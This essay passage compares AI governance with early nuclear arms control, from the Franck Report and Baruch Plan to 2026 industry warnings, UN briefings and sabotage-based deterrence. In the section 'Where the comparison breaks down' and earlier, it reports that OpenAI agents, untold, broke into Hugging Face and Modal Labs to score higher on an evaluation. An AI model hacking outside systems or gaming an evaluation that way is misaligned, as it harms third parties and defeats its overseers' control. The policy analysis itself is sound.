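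### What writers of 2025 do with the old texts

Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" now has a broader meaning. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses it for a period in which AI speeds up research so much that a century of technological progress takes only a few years. Its list of resulting problems includes new weapons and dictatorships that rely on AI. Good was thinking of one machine designing a better one. The paper's broader concern is closer to von Neumann's worry in 1955 that technology was outgrowing the institutions that had to cope with it.

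Wiener now has two reputations, depending on which of his works people quote. Critch and Russell use the 1960 essay and present him as a forerunner of alignment. Müller's history of digital ethics, written in 2022 and posted online in August 2025, quotes *Cybernetics* and *The Human Use of Human Beings* and presents him as a critic of leaders who use machines or machine-like methods to control people. Both descriptions are accurate. Müller is less convincing when he says that the atomic bomb was a starting point for Wiener's critical view of technology. In the passage Müller quotes, Wiener says he saw the new machines' potential for good and evil "long before Nagasaki", so the bomb changed what he was willing to do about that potential rather than making him aware of it.

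Pessimists Archive also quotes Wiener, to show that experts have given this warning before and been wrong. Factories without workers did not arrive when Wiener predicted. But he set no date for his warning about machines that follow instructions literally, so the passage of seventy years can't refute it.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is the most alarming recent book in the tradition that began with Good. It argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Yudkowsky's career connects the book to Good, but its main argument depends on how companies now make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers in a model until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing goals into it, and they cannot tell from the numbers what goals it has acquired. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such systems as grown, not crafted.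 If they are right, Wiener was too optimistic when he warned people to be sure of the purpose they put into a machine, because he assumed they would know how to put one in.

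## Is AI comparable to the atomic bomb?

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt work on superintelligent AI by treaty. In 1945 and 1946, many of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb campaigned for an international authority to control it, and people in the AI industry now often compare themselves to those scientists. Christopher Nolan, who directed *Oppenheimer* (2023), says that AI researchers call the present an "Oppenheimer moment" (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by The Odyssey director Chris Nolan*). It isn't obvious whether they mean the time before the Trinity test, when Oppenheimer could still have refused to go on, or the time after it, when he could only advise a government that owned the bomb.

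### What the atomic scientists asked for

On 11 June 1945, five weeks before the Trinity test, a committee of seven at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, finished a secret report for the government. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years, because scientists elsewhere already knew the basic physics and a country as large as the Soviet Union almost certainly had uranium. The committee thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

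The Franck committee did not think that a larger stockpile would make Americans safe, because an enemy who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first. It estimated that ten tons of atomic explosives could destroy 500 square miles of city. The only defence would be to scatter the country's industry and population so widely that no area of that size was worth attacking. The committee knew how hard this would be, and raised it to show what Americans would face without an international agreement.

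The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. It argued that other countries would hardly trust an American offer to ban a weapon that Americans had built in secret and dropped without warning. It also argued that anyone who thought an agreement impossible had even more reason to wait, because revealing the bomb would start an arms race and use up the American lead. This second argument was weaker than Franck's committee could have known. Soviet spies had already told Moscow about the project, so silence would have gained less time than the committee supposed. On 21 June the government's advisers on the bomb confirmed that they saw no alternative to using it.

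Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist on the committee, tried again on 17 July, the day after the Trinity test. He and 69 colleagues asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published his surrender terms and Japan had refused them. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) warned that the first nation to use the bomb might be opening the door to "devastation on an unimaginable scale". According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, which reprints the *Szilard Petition*, neither Truman nor the Secretary of War saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima.

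After Hiroshima the scientists could campaign in public. *One World or None*, a collection of essays by Einstein, Oppenheimer and others, became a best-seller in 1946. The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New*, from September 2026, recalls an earlier editorial, also titled "One World or None", that the magazine's editor Freda Kirchwey wrote within days of the bombing. She argued that humanity would sooner or later destroy itself unless an international body with real power took charge of the bomb. By October 1945, though, the magazine considered world government unfeasible for the moment, observing that fear of a possible enemy was "politically more potent" than the more distant fear of atomic destruction.

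### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The American government did take up the idea of international control. In January 1946 it asked a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, for a policy, and the committee turned to a group of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. Oppenheimer, the group's physicist, shaped most of their plan. The Department of State's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, called the plan "a place to begin".

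The consultants doubted that inspectors could police countries that ran their own uranium mines and processing plants, since the same plant can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs. They proposed that a United Nations authority own all the mines and plants. Any government with its own uranium mine would then be breaking the rules, so inspectors would not have to work out what it meant to do with the uranium. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no nation would gain much by seizing those on its own soil. The consultants also expected to "denature" uranium so that it could run a power station but not explode, but this later proved impossible.

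Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Baruch's one major change was to demand guaranteed punishment for violators, with no country able to veto it in the Security Council. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) identifies other important changes. Baruch left mining to private industry, and he wanted a survey of Soviet uranium before the United States gave anything up.

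The survey may have mattered more than the veto. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its uranium and of its progress towards a bomb. Baruch's plan asked it to give up both before the United States had decided whether to go ahead. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which the Americans would destroy their bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect and countries would discuss enforcement afterwards. On 31 December 1946 ten countries voted for Baruch's plan while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan failed within weeks.

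Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that removing any one of its several causes would not have prevented it. Stalin was committed to having his own bomb. Many American officials thought they had years to spare. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1948 that comparing Soviet with American industry was "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". Inspection was the hardest problem, because any inspection thorough enough to satisfy the Americans would have shown them where to aim their bombs, and Stalin would not have allowed it. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better drafting could have saved the plan, though they admit that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

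The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959. Even so, control did not fail completely. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, sends inspectors to check that civilian uranium does not go into weapons. According to the history page of Y-12, a weapons plant at Oak Ridge, inspection was the method the 1946 report had rejected. Most countries later promised by treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and only nine now have them. Los Alamos National Laboratory counts these safeguards as part of the Baruch Plan's legacy. The safeguards took more than twenty years to develop and left the largest arsenals in place.

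### The warnings of 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the journalist Beatrice Nolan (2026) describes it as asking the US government to help build the means of slowing AI development, in case that becomes necessary. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures. The signatories include Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

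The letter did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defends the letter, arguing that companies and governments will need time to prepare and that if they wait until they need to slow down, it will be too late or they will have to use much cruder methods.

A week earlier OpenAI had revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and another company, Modal Labs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said the industry might have to pace its work to give society time to adjust.

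Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). The news agency ANI reported that he wanted outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

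Both men briefed the United Nations Security Council on 23 September. Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* reports that Altman said laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, objected to "fear-based narratives" and called unequal access to powerful AI a bigger risk than the AI itself, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026).

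Governments offered much less than the executives had asked for. The day before the briefing, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulator in the Council, while China's ambassador called for stronger rules and cooperation across borders, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Trump met Chinese leader Xi Jinping on 24 September. Axios reported the next day that the two countries had agreed to a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves, and no court can enforce it.

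In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to hand them over to an international body on conditions that suited American interests. No government has proposed anything comparable for AI.

### What the two cases share

A nuclear war would have been irreversible, and the release of an AI system that resists control might be too. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that governments therefore already have a legal duty to act. They rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delay when the harm may be irreversible. They also cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. But the survey asked whether such a catastrophe was plausible, and a person can answer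 yes while thinking it very unlikely.

The precautionary principle is also hard to apply when every choice carries risk. If a careful company slows down, a careless one might take the lead. Physicists could calculate an upper limit on the risk that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but no one knows how to calculate such a limit for AI.

AI companies are also in a race. Axios calls their position a prisoner's dilemma, but whether it is one depends on what they want most. The table shows one company's payoffs in an invented example, and its rival's payoffs are the same with the roles swapped.

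| Company's payoff | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 1 |

This company would rather slow down if its rival does, because it values a safe outcome more than winning a dangerous race. If it thinks the rival will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), so it should slow down whenever p is above one half. It races only if it doubts the rival, so inspectors who could confirm that the rival had slowed down would solve the problem. But if winning alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the company would race whatever its rival did. That would be a true prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement would need penalties as well as inspectors.

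Franck and colleagues assumed that countries were in the first position. They wrote that countries wanted a deal and lacked only the trust to make one. Stalin's behaviour suggests that they were wrong about him. AI companies may be in either position, and we can't tell which from their statements, since a company that wanted to win alone would also call for everyone to slow down. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helps lead a UN panel on AI, told the Security Council that "the race is not a law of nature", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. He blamed the companies' own choices.

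In both cases, too, some of the people who built the technology warned against it. An opinion article on Common Dreams concludes that scientists have considerable influence, and so moral responsibility. The events of 1945 hardly support the claim about influence, since the government overruled Franck's committee and Truman didn't see Szilard's petition in time. The builders of AI have more power. Amodei can choose to delay a model, a choice no scientist in Chicago had with the bomb. Unlike Franck's committee, he also has a commercial interest in what governments do. This interest is a reason to check the warnings carefully, but it doesn't make them false.

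### Where the comparison breaks down

A bomb has no goal and stays where it is until someone moves it. By contrast, OpenAI's agents attacked other companies, without being told to, to score higher on an evaluation. Zaidi and Dafoe made a similar point in 2021, writing that accidents with nuclear weapons are probably easier to manage because bombs are not complex systems that adapt.

The Nation finds the parallels between AI and the bomb striking but argues that AI could be worse, mainly because the fate of the world "stayed in human hands" throughout the Cold War, when a person had to give the order and a few people refused. In one well-known case, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported incoming American missiles. He correctly judged it a false alarm.

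This is a good argument against letting a machine decide when to launch, which Wiener feared in 1960. It applies less clearly to AI in general. The Nation's claim that people are "preparing to give up" control is a forecast, and in July people could still stop the agents. Human control was not especially safe either, since people built the arsenals and more than once came close to using them.

Uranium is also much easier to guard than software. The Hiroshima bomb needed about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, and separating it took enormous plants and a large part of the Manhattan Project's budget. A trained AI model is a file that can be copied. If it contains a trillion numbers of one byte each, someone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it in about two hours and 15 minutes, and the owner would still have the original.

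Training such a model, however, takes huge numbers of specialised chips that only a few firms can make. Chips are therefore more like uranium than software is, but the resemblance weakens over time. A kilogram of enriched uranium is no more explosive today than in 1945, whereas researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. If their methods halved the number of chips needed for a given task every year, a treaty limit of 100,000 chips would, after three years, allow work that once needed 800,000.

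Governments owned the early nuclear industry, which sold almost nothing to the public. Companies build AI and sell it to hospitals, schools and other businesses, so controls that stop dangerous uses may also stop useful ones. Zaidi and Dafoe point to another difference that affects arms control. Once a country can retaliate after any attack, more bombs add little to its security. There is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful to a state, so rivals have less reason to stop at their current level.

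Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the comparison more thoroughly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI is more like electricity or the internet than like a weapon. In their view, a new invention changes the world only as people work out how to use it, which usually takes decades, so society has time to adapt. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners rearranged the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make computer systems and institutions more resilient. They oppose keeping AI in a few hands, the way governments kept the bomb, because they think this would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

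The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence both for and against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The agents did damage without any business having to adopt them, so slow adoption does not protect against a system that acts outside where its owner put it. But Delangue told the Security Council that his company had defended itself with AI, which is the kind of resilience Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. One contained attack is not enough to decide between these views.

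### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) borrows from nuclear strategy. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They think AI is leading to something similar to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack, so neither dared to attack first. They call the AI version mutual assured AI malfunction.

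In their account, a country about to build a superintelligent machine will either control it, and might then be able to dominate every other country, or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. Its rivals have good reason to stop the project in both cases, and they have the means. They could spy on it, sabotage the model's training by hacking, cut the power to the data centre or, as a last resort, bomb it. A government that expects this will not try to build the machine.

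Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think governments are already more or less in this position, and they suggest ways to make it more stable. They say governments should announce in advance which projects would provoke which response, so that a surprise doesn't lead to war. Governments should also put data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and track advanced chips much as they track uranium.

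The comparison with the Cold War is weaker than the name suggests. Under mutual assured destruction, a country threatens to retaliate for an attack that everyone can see. Here it threatens to strike before anything has happened, because of what a rival seems about to do, which is closer to the preventive war that people debated in 1950. Wohlstetter's team made the nuclear standoff safer by protecting bombers from surprise attack, but a country that protected its data centres in the same way would weaken the threat of sabotage, and its rivals might decide to attack before it finished.

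The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected in 2025 that deterrence of this kind has an "observability problem". Governments can count data centres from the air but can't easily tell what the computers inside are doing. Suppose an attack does 10 units of harm, because it risks war, and a rival's success does 100. Attacking a project then makes sense only if its chance of success is above one in ten. If 50 projects look alike from outside and only one will succeed, each has a one in 50 chance, so the government attacks none of them and the successful one goes ahead.

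David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute), had a related worry that governments may not have time to act if they wait until AI has begun to improve itself rapidly. They would therefore have to draw the line earlier, when the danger is less obvious. Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, replied to their critics that deterrence does not require perfect information and is still the best option.

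Nuclear deterrence also relied on guesses, but even AI developers can be slow to understand what their own systems have done. The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI says it did not find that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July. A foreign government would presumably have needed longer.

### Which lessons apply to AI policy

The most useful lesson of 1946 is that the order of concessions matters. The American and Soviet plans each required the other side to go first, and each side could see what it would lose if the deal then collapsed. A treaty on AI would have the same problem if it required China to open its data centres before the United States limited its own, or the other way round. Negotiators can test a draft by asking what each country would have given away if talks broke down after each stage.

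Inspection raises a milder form of the old problem of spying. An inspector who learned how a company trains its models could pass valuable secrets to a competitor, but would not be choosing targets for bombers. Inspectors might only need to count chips and measure electricity use, without reading any software. Researchers are still working out whether that would catch a determined cheat, and "Pacing the Frontier" asks the government to support this kind of research.

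The forecasts of the 1940s are also a reason to be careful about relying on a technological lead. Franck and colleagues were nearly right about how long the American monopoly would last, while Groves, who knew more secrets than they did, was badly wrong. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States leads China in AI "by a lot" and will stay ahead. He may be right, but in 1946 the same belief about the atomic bomb made American officials less willing to bargain when their position was strongest.

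History gives less reason to count on a disaster to persuade people. After Hiroshima, everyone knew what the bomb could do, and governments still failed to agree. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that people may have to decide how to control a future technology before it does any such visible harm. The July attack alarmed Altman, but it killed nobody, and most people have never heard of Modal Labs.

Smaller agreements have a better record. In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line for emergencies and agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, under water and in space. Neither step required them to trust each other much or give up any bombs. The incident channel between the United States and China resembles that emergency line far more than the Baruch Plan, and Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to make biological weapons is also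 limited enough for rivals to accept. Neither would stop a race to build more capable machines, just as the test ban did not stop either side from building more bombs.
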